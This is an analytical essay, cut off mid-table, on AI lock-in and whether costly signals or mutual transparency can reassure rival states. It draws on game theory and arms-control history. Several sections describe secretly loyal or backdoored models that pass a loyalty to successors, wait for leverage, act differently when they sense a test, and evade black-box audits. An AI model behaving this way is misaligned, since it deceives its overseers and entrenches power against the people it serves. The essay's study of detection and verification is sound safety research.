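# Costly signals and reciprocal transparency when the absence of AI lock-in cannot be proven

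## What AI lock-in is and why its absence cannot be proven

AI lock-in means fixing values or power in AI systems or institutions so firmly that people in the future cannot realistically change them. A government might staff its army and police with machines that enforce one constitution forever. A company might train a model that secretly serves its founder and passes this behavior on to every model it helps build. As far as outsiders can tell, neither fully exists today, but their ability to check is limited.

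Suppose a powerful state truthfully says it has locked nothing in. Its rival would like to believe this, since otherwise it must prepare for the worst, but no inspection can confirm it. Game theory and arms control offer two remedies. One is the costly signal, an action that a pretender would lose too much by copying. The other is reciprocal transparency, in which each side opens part of its affairs on condition that the other does the same. Whether either can work for AI depends on what a state could be hiding and why nobody can rule it out.

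### How AI could hold values in place

The fullest account of the lock-in mechanism is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. They are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

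The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because calling a change "impossible" requires specifying who might make it and what options they have. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that in some central cases rulers could change course but never will. The plainer sense of lock-in, values that later people cannot realistically change, is usually enough for a rival's purposes. But the probabilistic definition uses the probability that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations. Lock-in in that sense is a fact about where a society is heading, which an inspector cannot observe directly.

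The argument that AI makes lock-in feasible starts with storage. Writing preserves values badly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored mind, whether an emulated human brain or a trained AI system, could answer such questions. An institution could also protect it from decay by keeping several copies, since the chance that random damage alters the majority falls exponentially with their number. Copies on different continents would survive anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign to destroy them.

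Someone also has to carry out the stored values. Human institutions rely on people who have their own desires, age and die, and sometimes join coups. AI systems could do all this work instead, although systems that keep learning might drift from their original goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list precautions an institution could take against drift. It could consult an unaltered copy of the original system on each hard case, brief several copies differently and compare their judgments, or often reset its working systems to a tested state. An institution sufficiently worried about drift could even ban whole lines of philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress.

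Finally, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch everyone else closely enough to stop any challenger, and could plausibly do so for millions of years.

The three authors consider the steps on storage and dominance solid. They are less sure of the middle step because, although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They also assume that people can solve the alignment problem, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend, given enough time. Their argument is about whether this is feasible, and they mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to do it.

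Much of this goes beyond what would concern a rival state. A command structure that lasted forty years would alarm a defense ministry, whether or not it could last a trillion. Lock-in also need not begin with global dominance. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that a single country could set up AI-enforced rules at home, and that these could last indefinitely if the country later became the global hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. The parts that matter between rivals are storage, staffing and timing. An institution could secure enough stability for a few decades at first and for centuries later, so there may be no sharp moment at which lock-in happens. An early inspection may find no lock-in because it has not happened yet.

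### Two forms it could take

One concrete form is a hidden loyalty trained into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. The paper mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. This falls far short of lock-in, but it shows that a widely used model can favor one person's views.

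A loyalty of this kind becomes lock-in when it outlasts the model that has it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, puts the threshold at the automation of AI research. Once a model can train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them without further help from whoever planted it. Such a model would do best to behave well for a long time and act only when it had enough leverage to entrench its principal.

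The other form is institutional. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a government could set it up. The government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then build all military and police AI to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI, and detect any attempt to build forces that would not obey. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions have not strayed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in person.

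The text could be a constitution, but a rule that the security forces answer to one office, whoever objects, would work as well. Such a rule could coexist with an ordinary amendment procedure on paper. Legislators could debate and vote, and nobody would learn that the machines ignore votes to change the protected clause until someone tried to change it.

### Why no search can settle the matter

Finding a single hidden loyalty or unamendable command rule would show that lock-in exists or is under way, but a search that finds neither shows only that lock-in was absent where the inspectors looked. Absence can be proven when inspectors can check every place something could be, but nobody can list all the systems that might be involved in lock-in, all the later changes to them, or all the situations in which they might act.

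Inspectors can examine only the systems they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of possible verification methods, notes that checks on public AI products would not reveal large hidden deployments, such as disinformation farms or cyberattack operations, and might leave a model's training history unknown. A state could submit every declared model to inspection and still keep the one that matters in a secret data center, which would be hard to find.

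A clean result also applies only to the time of the inspection. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* observes that frontier models are never really finished, because companies release them in stages and keep training them throughout deployment. A model that was clean in March may no longer be clean in June. The same is true of institutions and intentions, since a government with no plan to entrench itself can form one after the inspectors leave.

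Even a declared model that nobody alters can have hidden behaviors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training, and a narrow loyalty is similar but more flexible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme action in favor of a particular politician when a user showed certain views, and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to provoke it, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician replaced the favored one.

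They then audited the models through conversation alone. Five standard questioning techniques found nothing in any model when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or even when they knew which condition triggered it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and in 3% or none on models whose poisoned examples had been diluted with ordinary data. Reading samples of the training data worked much better, and a second AI model could pick out poisoned examples even when they were rare, though with less precision. A developer can run these checks on its own data, but a foreign inspector would have to ask for the data and then check it without knowing whether it was complete.

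*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* reasonably argues that a developer checking its own model for an intruder's work faces a smaller search than it seems, because few people are plausible principals: about 25 of high priority, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if one counts every insider with access to training. An auditor could test for each by name. Lamerton and Roger's results give this some support, since a 17% success rate becomes near certainty after a few dozen tries. Between rival states, however, the developer is the suspect. A government's AI is also expected to obey the government, so a test would have to show how the system behaves when power passes lawfully to someone its builders dislike. That situation is rare in real life, and a simulation of it may be easy to recognise.

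Formal results show that both features weaken testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models whose behavior depends on a condition that rarely occurs in tests. If each test has a chance ε of meeting the condition, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, and the smallest error an evaluator can guarantee shrinks only as fast as that quantity. If the chance is one in ten thousand, an evaluator who runs ten thousand tests still has a 37% chance of never seeing the condition.

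Santos-Grueiro (2026) shows in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can detect cues that it is being tested, any finite set of tests is compatible with several underlying aims. These aims produce the same good behavior during the tests and different behavior elsewhere. He trained a small language model to demonstrate the effect. It complied perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and less reliably when the prompt only implied it. Testing is still useful because it finds violations and puts bounds on behavior within the situations it covers.

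Reading the model's internals would help, but only up to a point. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient outside testing will find, and can give certain simple networks one that even full inspection will not reveal. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) established the second result for a class of deep networks. These proofs do not cover every method of attack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that a defender with the weights and enough labeled trigger examples can reconstruct any backdoor that entered only through the labels of poisoned training data.

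An institution that wants to lock something in has the same problem when it checks its own AI systems, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss. A disloyal system might misbehave only on an input that it can recognise but testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden et al. propose supervising the system whenever such an input arrives, running thousands of copies through varied situations, and reading its internal computations with tools that may improve a great deal. These checks all require possession of the system, so the builder may come to know quite well whether its AI is loyal while a foreign rival does not.

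### What a rival does with the doubt

States have long lived with hostile neighbors partly because they could wait for them to change. Leaders die and their successors think differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, so the effect may be smaller than it seems. Revolts, new technologies and foreign examples have changed regimes too. Lock-in would remove most of these sources of change. A state facing a locked-in rival cannot expect it to become less hostile, and if the rival is also growing stronger, waiting worsens the state's position.

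The rival therefore has reasons to act on suspicion alone. It may arm, sabotage the data centers or training runs it fears, or entrench its own values first, so that if one set of values becomes permanent, it will be the one the rival thinks is right. In that last case, two governments that had locked nothing in could bring about the lock-in they both feared. A modest suspicion might be enough to prompt such action, because the loss from lock-in would be permanent.

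Monitoring could calm such fears, but only if both sides want it. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) argues that an exchange of warnings between Washington and Beijing is most plausible when neither can be certain that a temporary lead will last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no incentive to take part.

### Signals, types and one calculation

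Game theorists model this sort of doubt as a signaling game between a sender, here the state or developer under suspicion, and a receiver, its rival. The sender knows a private fact about itself, called its type, which the receiver wants to know but cannot see. The sender takes an action, called the signal, and the receiver observes it, revises its belief about the sender's type and responds. In this case, the sender is either an honest actor, which has locked nothing in and says so, or a faker, which has locked something in, or means to, and pretends otherwise.

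The textbook example of a costly signal is education. Suppose half of all workers are able and worth 10 to an employer, the other half are worth nothing, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing in this example, but each unit of it costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with six units, an able worker gains 4 by enrolling and a less able one would lose 2, so only the able enroll. This is a separating outcome, in which the two types behave differently and employers can tell them apart. If employers expect only two units, both types gain by enrolling. In this pooling outcome, employers pay everyone the average of 5 and learn nothing from the certificate.

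A bare declaration that "we have locked nothing in" requires nothing of either honest actors or fakers, so both will make it. Most real measures fall between that declaration and the six units of schooling. Fakers can pass them, but less often than honest actors can.

Suppose that the receiver begins 80% confident that the sender is honest, and that the sender then undergoes a check which honest actors pass 95% of the time and fakers 40% of the time. Out of a hundred such senders, 80 would be honest and 76 of them would pass; 20 would be fakers and 8 of them would pass. So 84 pass in all, and 76 of those are honest:

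P(honest | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 0.90

Passing raises confidence from 80% to about 90%. Failing would change it far more, lowering it to 25%, because 4 honest senders and 12 fakers fail. The evidence is lopsided even though neither result is conclusive.

The result depends on how much more often honest actors pass than fakers do. For a pass to raise confidence to 99%, the check must let through fewer than 4% of fakers. For certainty it must let through none, which is impossible because of the combination of undeclared systems, later changes and hidden triggers. Repeating the same check helps little if the fakers passed because it does not cover what they are hiding. But a well-chosen measure can reduce the 40% pass rate among fakers. They pass by building duplicate facilities, doctoring records and keeping insiders quiet, and the measure can make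 all of that more expensive or more likely to fail.

A rival therefore has to decide how much confidence is enough and what would provide it. The amount depends on what the rival stands to lose if it is wrong, and technical analysis cannot settle it. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results from seismology. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

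## The case for building trust through costly signals

The stakes determine how confident a rival must be in an actor's honesty before it can cooperate. Suppose that, compared with holding back, the rival gains g by cooperating with an honest actor and loses ℓ by cooperating with a faker. Cooperation is worth the risk if the rival puts the probability of honesty above ℓ / (g + ℓ). If g and ℓ are equal, this threshold is 50%. If ℓ is nine times g, the threshold is 90%, and if ℓ is ninety-nine times g, it is 99%.

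Optimists about costly signals think an honest state can usually find a gesture that moves a wary rival past this threshold, because dishonest states would not make the same gesture. The theory behind this view began in the economics of hiring.

### From job applicants to governments

The schooling example in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) depends critically on the assumption that schooling costs less for more productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same wages would buy the same amount, and employers would learn nothing from it. Expense alone is therefore not evidence of sincerity. A government that spends a billion dollars on a safety institute shows that it can afford one, but an insincere government with the same budget could do the same.

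In Spence's model, employers can choose from a range of education requirements that all separate able workers from less able ones. Raising the requirement within that range places a greater burden on able workers and doesn't affect the less able. Able workers can even end up worse off than if nobody signaled. A suspicious government that keeps asking for more concessions could harm an honest rival in the same way.

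The model also fits world politics less well because a state judging a rival has only one case to learn from. Employers hire many people, see how each turns out and adjust their beliefs, so their reading of a diploma stays roughly accurate. A state that misjudges a lock-in may find out only when it can no longer respond.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to states and distinguished two ways a leader can make a message costly. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. They can also tie their own hands by creating a cost they bear only if they break their word, such as voters' anger at a leader who backs down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as the difference between signaling and commitment. Sinking costs can reveal what a government already wants, while tying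 hands changes its later incentives. The difference matters for lock-in because a government that is honest today could change its mind next year, and the money it has already spent would give it no reason to keep its word.

Fearon's leaders mostly want to convince an opponent that they will fight. Reassurance has the opposite aim, and the ideal signal for it would cost an honest actor nothing and ruin a dishonest one. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one.

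### How cooperation can begin between states that distrust each other

The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked when two states that mean each other no harm can discover this about each other. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that they can if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates his model with simple payoffs, in which a benign state likes mutual cooperation best and a hostile one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates.

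| Outcome for the state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperating partner | 1 | 2 |
| Neither side cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Both of Kydd's types suffer equally when a partner exploits them, but only the hostile type gives up something it wants by behaving well. A faker resembles the hostile type in wanting its rival's trust in order to use it. Kydd's types don't correspond exactly to the honest actor and the faker, however, because a state could be aggressive without having locked anything in, and a permanent constitution could be peaceful.

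With these payoffs, g and ℓ are both 1, so in a single encounter a benign state cooperates only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to be benign. Kydd's solution adds an earlier round with different stakes. Let α be the stakes of the first round, with those of the second set to 1, and let t be the probability each side initially assigns to the other being benign. Suppose t is below one half, so that neither side would cooperate in a single encounter, and suppose benign states cooperate in the second round only if both sides cooperated in the first.

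A hostile state that defects at once can expect 2αt, since it exploits a benign partner with probability t and meets only defection afterwards. If it poses as benign, it can expect α(2t − 1) + 2t: a poorer first round, followed by a chance to exploit a trusting partner at full stakes. It prefers to defect at once when α is greater than 2t. A benign state, by the same arithmetic, can expect α(3t − 1) + 2t from cooperating and αt from defecting, so it will take the risk when α is less than 2t / (1 − 2t). The first round therefore separates the types when

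2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

If each side thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is benign, the stakes in the first round must be between two thirds and twice those in the second. If they are lower, a hostile state loses too little by pretending to be benign, and if they are higher, even a benign state won't risk going first. Such a range always exists, which is why Kydd concludes that benign states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first.

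However, the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. At one chance in ten, it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25, so two governments would have to agree fairly exactly on what counts as a fifth or a quarter of the stakes in a contest over advanced AI. In Kydd's best-known historical case, the end of the Cold War, the stakes could at least be measured in familiar units such as missiles and divisions.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for real money. The computer paired them at random, assigned each a benign or hostile type, and told both players the chance that a partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After the first round, each player guessed the partner's type. The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly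 85% when they were highest. Players' trust also rose more after a costlier signal.

But the effect was much weaker than the theory requires. Under the best conditions, with high initial trust and moderate stakes, only 54% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at moderate stakes. Many players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified, which cost them money. In one high-trust condition, a benign player could expect 91 cents from cooperating first and 65 cents from holding back.

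Trained officials might calculate better than students, but they would not know the true odds, and the students could lose only pocket money. The experiment is good evidence that costly signals change beliefs, and fair evidence that a benign government should expect some of its signals to fail.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, fills gaps in Fearon's two categories by classifying costs according to when the sender incurs them and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. The sender incurs sunk costs when it signals, regardless of what it does later. It incurs tied-hands costs later, and only if it breaks its word. Quek adds installment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs when it signals but can recover by keeping its word.

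Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The table gives one of their examples for each.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Installment | Over time | None | Continuing to account for AI chips in data centers |
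| Reducible | At once | Recovers some or all of the cost | Investing in more interpretable models |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Publicly promising to test and evaluate models |

Most real gestures mix these kinds. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Upkeep has a weakness that construction lacks, because the sender can stop paying for it. Chip accounting has the same weakness, since a government could abandon it in the year it mattered most. Quek therefore suggests backing such installments with tied hands, so that stopping carries a penalty.

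The fourfold scheme sorts costs by timing and conditions, so a measure can fit one of its categories without deterring a faker. A testing facility, for example, costs a faker about as much as it costs an honest developer. Interpretable models, whose inner workings are easier to read, look more promising. An honest developer can recover the expense because such models are easier to debug and to sell to cautious customers, whereas a developer with a hidden loyalty to protect would be paying for tools that might expose it.

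A public promise binds a government only if someone can discover a breach and make the government suffer for it. CSET warns that companies may count costs differently from governments. A government may therefore misjudge how costly a company's signal was. CSET also warns that openness for the sake of signaling can conflict with privacy and security.

### Which costs people find convincing

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, every respondent read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. The ratings ran from 0 (very unlikely)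 to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

At the low level, only reducible costs raised credibility, by 0.93 points. For the other three kinds, a low-cost threat was slightly less credible than a costless one, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. At the high level, reducible costs added 1.84 points over a costless threat, sunk costs 0.85 and tied hands 0.46. Installment costs added 0.35, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount future payments.

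The advantage of reducible costs may be smaller than these gains suggest. When every cost was zero, average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so wording alone shifted them by more than a point. Reducible costs had the lowest average at zero cost. At a cost of 2, they were less convincing than a tied-hands threat that cost nothing, and at a cost of 10, the two were about equally convincing.

A larger difficulty is that Quek's respondents were judging a threat, whereas a state accused of lock-in has to give an assurance. Country X either goes to war or does not, so everyone can see when it has carried out its threat and can recover the cost of its signal. A promise never to lock anything in has no date at which it is fulfilled. For AI, something else would have to offset an honest developer's reducible cost, as interpretable models might. Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than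 showing toughness, because the usual cooperative gestures leave even an honest sender more exposed, while a state that wants to look tough can often find signals that cost a determined sender nothing.

Even a costless threat persuaded 54% of Quek's respondents, but it would be rash to assume that a defense ministry would believe a costless assurance as readily. His results tentatively support avoiding small signals whose costs cannot be recovered, because these may have no effect and there is slight evidence that they do harm.

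### Why AI developers need to show that they are benign

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the practical case in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, shortly before the US election of November 2024. He argues that if developers and governments cannot show each other that their work is benign, each will cut corners on safety for fear that the others are doing so. A company that could see its competitors taking precautions could more easily take them itself, and the same is true of armies.

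Brundage calls an AI system or its developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal the means to do so. They should also be able to rely on what the developer says about its risks and about how people use its technology. Finally, the developer should have no plan to harm others, and if that changed, visible signs should appear early enough for others to act.

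The condition on early signs is the hardest to meet for lock-in, because signs of a secretly loyal model might appear too late or never. Brundage's standard is in some ways stricter than honesty about lock-in, since it also covers accidents and theft. It doesn't cover economic harm, such as one country's AI industry overtaking another's.

He concedes that the evidence is hard to supply. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and the information that would reassure outsiders may give away trade secrets or weaken security. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even for cars, a much narrower technology. But he also points to nuclear and chemical inspections, which rivals designed to protect each other's secrets. AI also needs inputs that outsiders can track, above all large amounts of computing power.

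His plan emphasizes computing power because, he argues, a rival government that has shown some projects to be benign will remain under suspicion until outsiders can rule out large secret ones. He would combine monitoring of computing power with arms-control methods and a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers, which he thinks is missing. The system would pay people who reported, for example, a hidden data center built from black-market chips or a laboratory that showed its auditors the wrong model. American financial regulators already pay for reports of fraud. If the system worked, few people would collect rewards, because the expectation of being reported would deter most cheating.

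The reward scheme would make faking riskier while burdening honest developers comparatively little. But it depends on people knowing the secret, and Brundage notes that people "currently" make the decisions about AI development. A project run largely by machines would have fewer employees who could report it.

Private developers may be unable to send expensive signals and still compete, as Rosenstock (2023) observes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. A careful company that spends heavily on reassurance could lose its market to one that does not. Rosenstock also suggests judging a signal partly by how easily a company could send it without doing what it stands for. A signal's cost to honest companies needs as much attention as this protection against fakers.

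### A test for any measure

Two comparisons decide whether a measure can separate honest actors from fakers. Let k be what the measure costs an honest actor in money, secrets and delay. A faker pays k too. It also pays x to conceal what it is hiding, and it runs a chance d of exposure, which would bring a loss L. The measure separates the types if

k < the honest actor's gain from trust

k + x + dL > the faker's gain from trust

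Suppose that k is 2, x is 3 and L is 100, all in the same unit. An honest actor gains 5 if its rival trusts it, mostly by spending less on arms. A faker gains 50, since a trusting rival will stand aside while the faker entrenches itself. The honest actor still gains 3 after subtracting k. The signal deters the faker only if 2 + 3 + 100d is more than 50, so d, the chance of exposure, must be above 0.45.

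A purely sunk cost cannot separate the honest actor from the faker. With no concealment costs or risk of exposure, it would have to be above 50 to deter the faker, but no honest actor would accept a cost above 5. In Spence's model, schooling separates workers because it costs the less able twice as much. A factor of two would be far too small here, because the signal would have to cost the faker more than ten times what it costs the honest actor.

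Quek's other categories of cost enter the inequality in different places. Installment costs add to k for both types, much as sunk costs do, unless the faker can stop paying early. Tied-hands costs enter through dL. Reducible costs are lower only for the honest actor. If both actors pay 6 at the outset and only the honest actor recovers 4, the honest actor's net cost is still 2, but the faker's rises by 4 to 6, and the necessary chance of exposure falls from 0.45 to 0.41. This helps, but deterring the faker still depends mostly on exposure.

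False alarms can deter honest actors from taking part. Suppose a measure wrongly labels an honest actor a faker with probability f, and a false accusation does as much damage as a true one. The expected cost of taking part is then 2 + 100f, which is below 5 only if f is under 3%. At the 5% failure rate for honest senders in the earlier example, honest actors would refuse to take part unless they could appeal or a first failure led to further review instead of a penalty.

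The calculation is also sensitive to L. If the faker would lose only 50 from exposure, d has to be above 0.90, and if it would lose 45 or less, even certain exposure is not enough. A penalty that is large enough today could fall below that level if AI made the faker far stronger in the meantime.

The faker's gain is probably the hardest number to estimate. A government that thinks its values should rule forever might put it at 1,000. L would then rise too, if exposure came early enough to take the prize away. In the first example, one can treat the loss of 100 as a forfeited prize of 50 plus a punishment of 50. With a prize of 1,000 and the same punishment, the faker would lose 1,050 on exposure, and d would have to be about 0.95. Larger prizes push the required d closer to 1. Costly signals therefore work best against an opportunist who would entrench itself if the gain were worth the risk,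 and worst against a government that believes its values should rule forever.

The risk of exposure can accumulate over several years. If a faker has a 10% chance of being caught each year, independently of the years before, its chance of having been caught passes 45% in the sixth year. Detection by then helps only if the lock-in takes longer than six years to complete.

### How several checks combine

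No single measure may reach the required level, so the optimist's case usually rests on using several. It is easiest to see how they combine by stating confidence as odds. In the earlier example the receiver began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and a pass multiplied those odds by 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375, giving 9.5 to 1, or 90%. A second check with the same pass rates multiplies the odds again, provided that it is independent, meaning that a faker who has passed one check is no likelier to pass the other:

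4 × 2.375 × 2.375 ≈ 22.6

Odds of 22.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 96%. Four such checks would raise the receiver's confidence above 99%, but 19% of honest actors would then fail at least one of them by accident. A receiver that wants high confidence from mediocre checks must therefore expect to investigate some honest actors.

Now suppose the fakers who pass the first check do so by keeping the important model in an undeclared data center, and the second check also covers only declared sites. Those fakers will pass the second check as often as honest actors do, so a second pass leaves the odds unchanged and the receiver's confidence at 90%, however thorough the inspectors were. If the weaknesses overlap only in part, so that 70% of the fakers who passed the first check would pass the second, confidence rises to about 93%.

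Lamerton and Roger's five questioning techniques shared a weakness of this sort, because they all relied on conversation to reveal the loyalty.

The cost test gives the same result. Suppose two measures each cost an honest actor 2 and each expose a faker with probability 0.25, while concealment still costs 3. The honest actor's total cost is 4, which is below its gain of 5. Deterring the faker now requires a chance of exposure above 0.43. Two independent measures barely achieve this, with a combined chance of 1 − 0.75², or just under 0.44. If both measures miss the same fakers, the combined chance stays at 0.25 and the faker takes part. A third measure with the same cost would raise the honest actor's total to 6, which exceeds its gain, so it would not take part.

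Honest actors can therefore take on only a few measures, and each has to catch fakers that the others would miss. A model audit combines well with Brundage's reward for whistleblowers, because an employee may know of a data center that isn't on any auditor's list. A second audit of the same declared models would add less, even if it used different software.

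## The case that a rising power's signals cannot be believed

The cost test works only if a state that fakes restraint would still suffer when exposed. A state whose AI is rapidly making it stronger might promise restraint while it is weak, then become too strong for anyone to punish if it breaks its word. A rival that foresees this has reason to discount whatever the state does in the meantime.

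Two works develop this objection. Yoder (2026) uses game theory and diplomatic history to explain why a state finds it harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a state that is about to become dominant and wants to stop its rivals from attacking first. Both works leave room for reassurance, though less than Kydd's model does.

### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

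Most scholars of international relations accept that a state can convince an adversary that it will fight, but a prominent group doubts that it can ever convince one that it is harmless. Yoder traces the difference partly to shifts in power. While a rising state is still weak, it has to get along with stronger states whether or not it shares their aims. If its aims are hostile, it has a further reason to behave well, because revealing them early would provoke opposition that might end its rise. Good behavior by a rising state is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

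Growing power makes threats more believable, because a rising state has less reason to bluff. A state that is willing to fight over an island today will be more willing once it is stronger. One that is unwilling today does better to back down and wait than to bluff and risk a war while it is weak.

Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s. China had done little to upset the international order, but this could only partly reassure American observers, because a China that meant to overturn the order later would also have cooperated then, to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. The United States hedged by competing with China in ways that stopped short of war.

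Kydd's more hopeful result depends on leaving out such shifts. It also requires substantial stakes in the first round. If the second round decides who dominates the world, a government may have nothing large enough to risk today.

Honest states also have reasons not to signal. Scholars usually recommend gestures such as cutting forces, passing up easy conquests, signing arms-control treaties, and buying defensive weapons even when offensive ones are more efficient. Yoder finds that most of these weaken the sender against third parties or the receiver. A treaty that helps both sides equally is poor evidence of good intentions, because a hostile state would sign it too. One that favors the receiver is better evidence but leaves an honest sender vulnerable. Honest states therefore tend to make small gestures, which hostile states can copy without giving up much. An AI developer that paused a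 training run to reassure one competitor would have the same problem, because it would also fall behind all its other competitors.

An honest state sometimes holds back because another state is already bearing the cost. In the late nineteenth century, a declining Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was content to let Britain pay for it.

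Even a clear gesture may concern an issue that matters little to the rival. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. The United States cares far more about shipping and regional military power than about the other two. A hostile state will attribute its provocations to whichever motive alarms its rival least, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining over a known dispute, by contrast, each government wants the other to know what it values most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

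The same doubt applies to gestures about AI. A government that let foreigners test its commercial chatbots might show that its consumer products were safe, but the tests would reveal little about who commands its automated forces.

Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. Formal models suggest that a rising state's signals can still be informative enough to avert preventive war between states with compatible aims, although large power shifts often leave enough doubt for a damaging rivalry. The declining state can also make the signals more informative. If it applies limited containment whatever the rising state does, a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. If it withdraws from a region, a hostile state has less reason to hide its aims there.

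### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise of peace

Tied-hands signals depend on someone punishing a broken promise. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested whether voters would do this, using a sample of 2,226 Americans recruited online in 2014. Respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbor and that the US president had either threatened to intervene or promised to stay out. The president then either kept to that position or reversed it. Some respondents also read that the president had reversed course because of new information and with the support of military experts.

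| What the president did | Approval | Approval of a president who reached the same outcome consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 53% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% | 53% |

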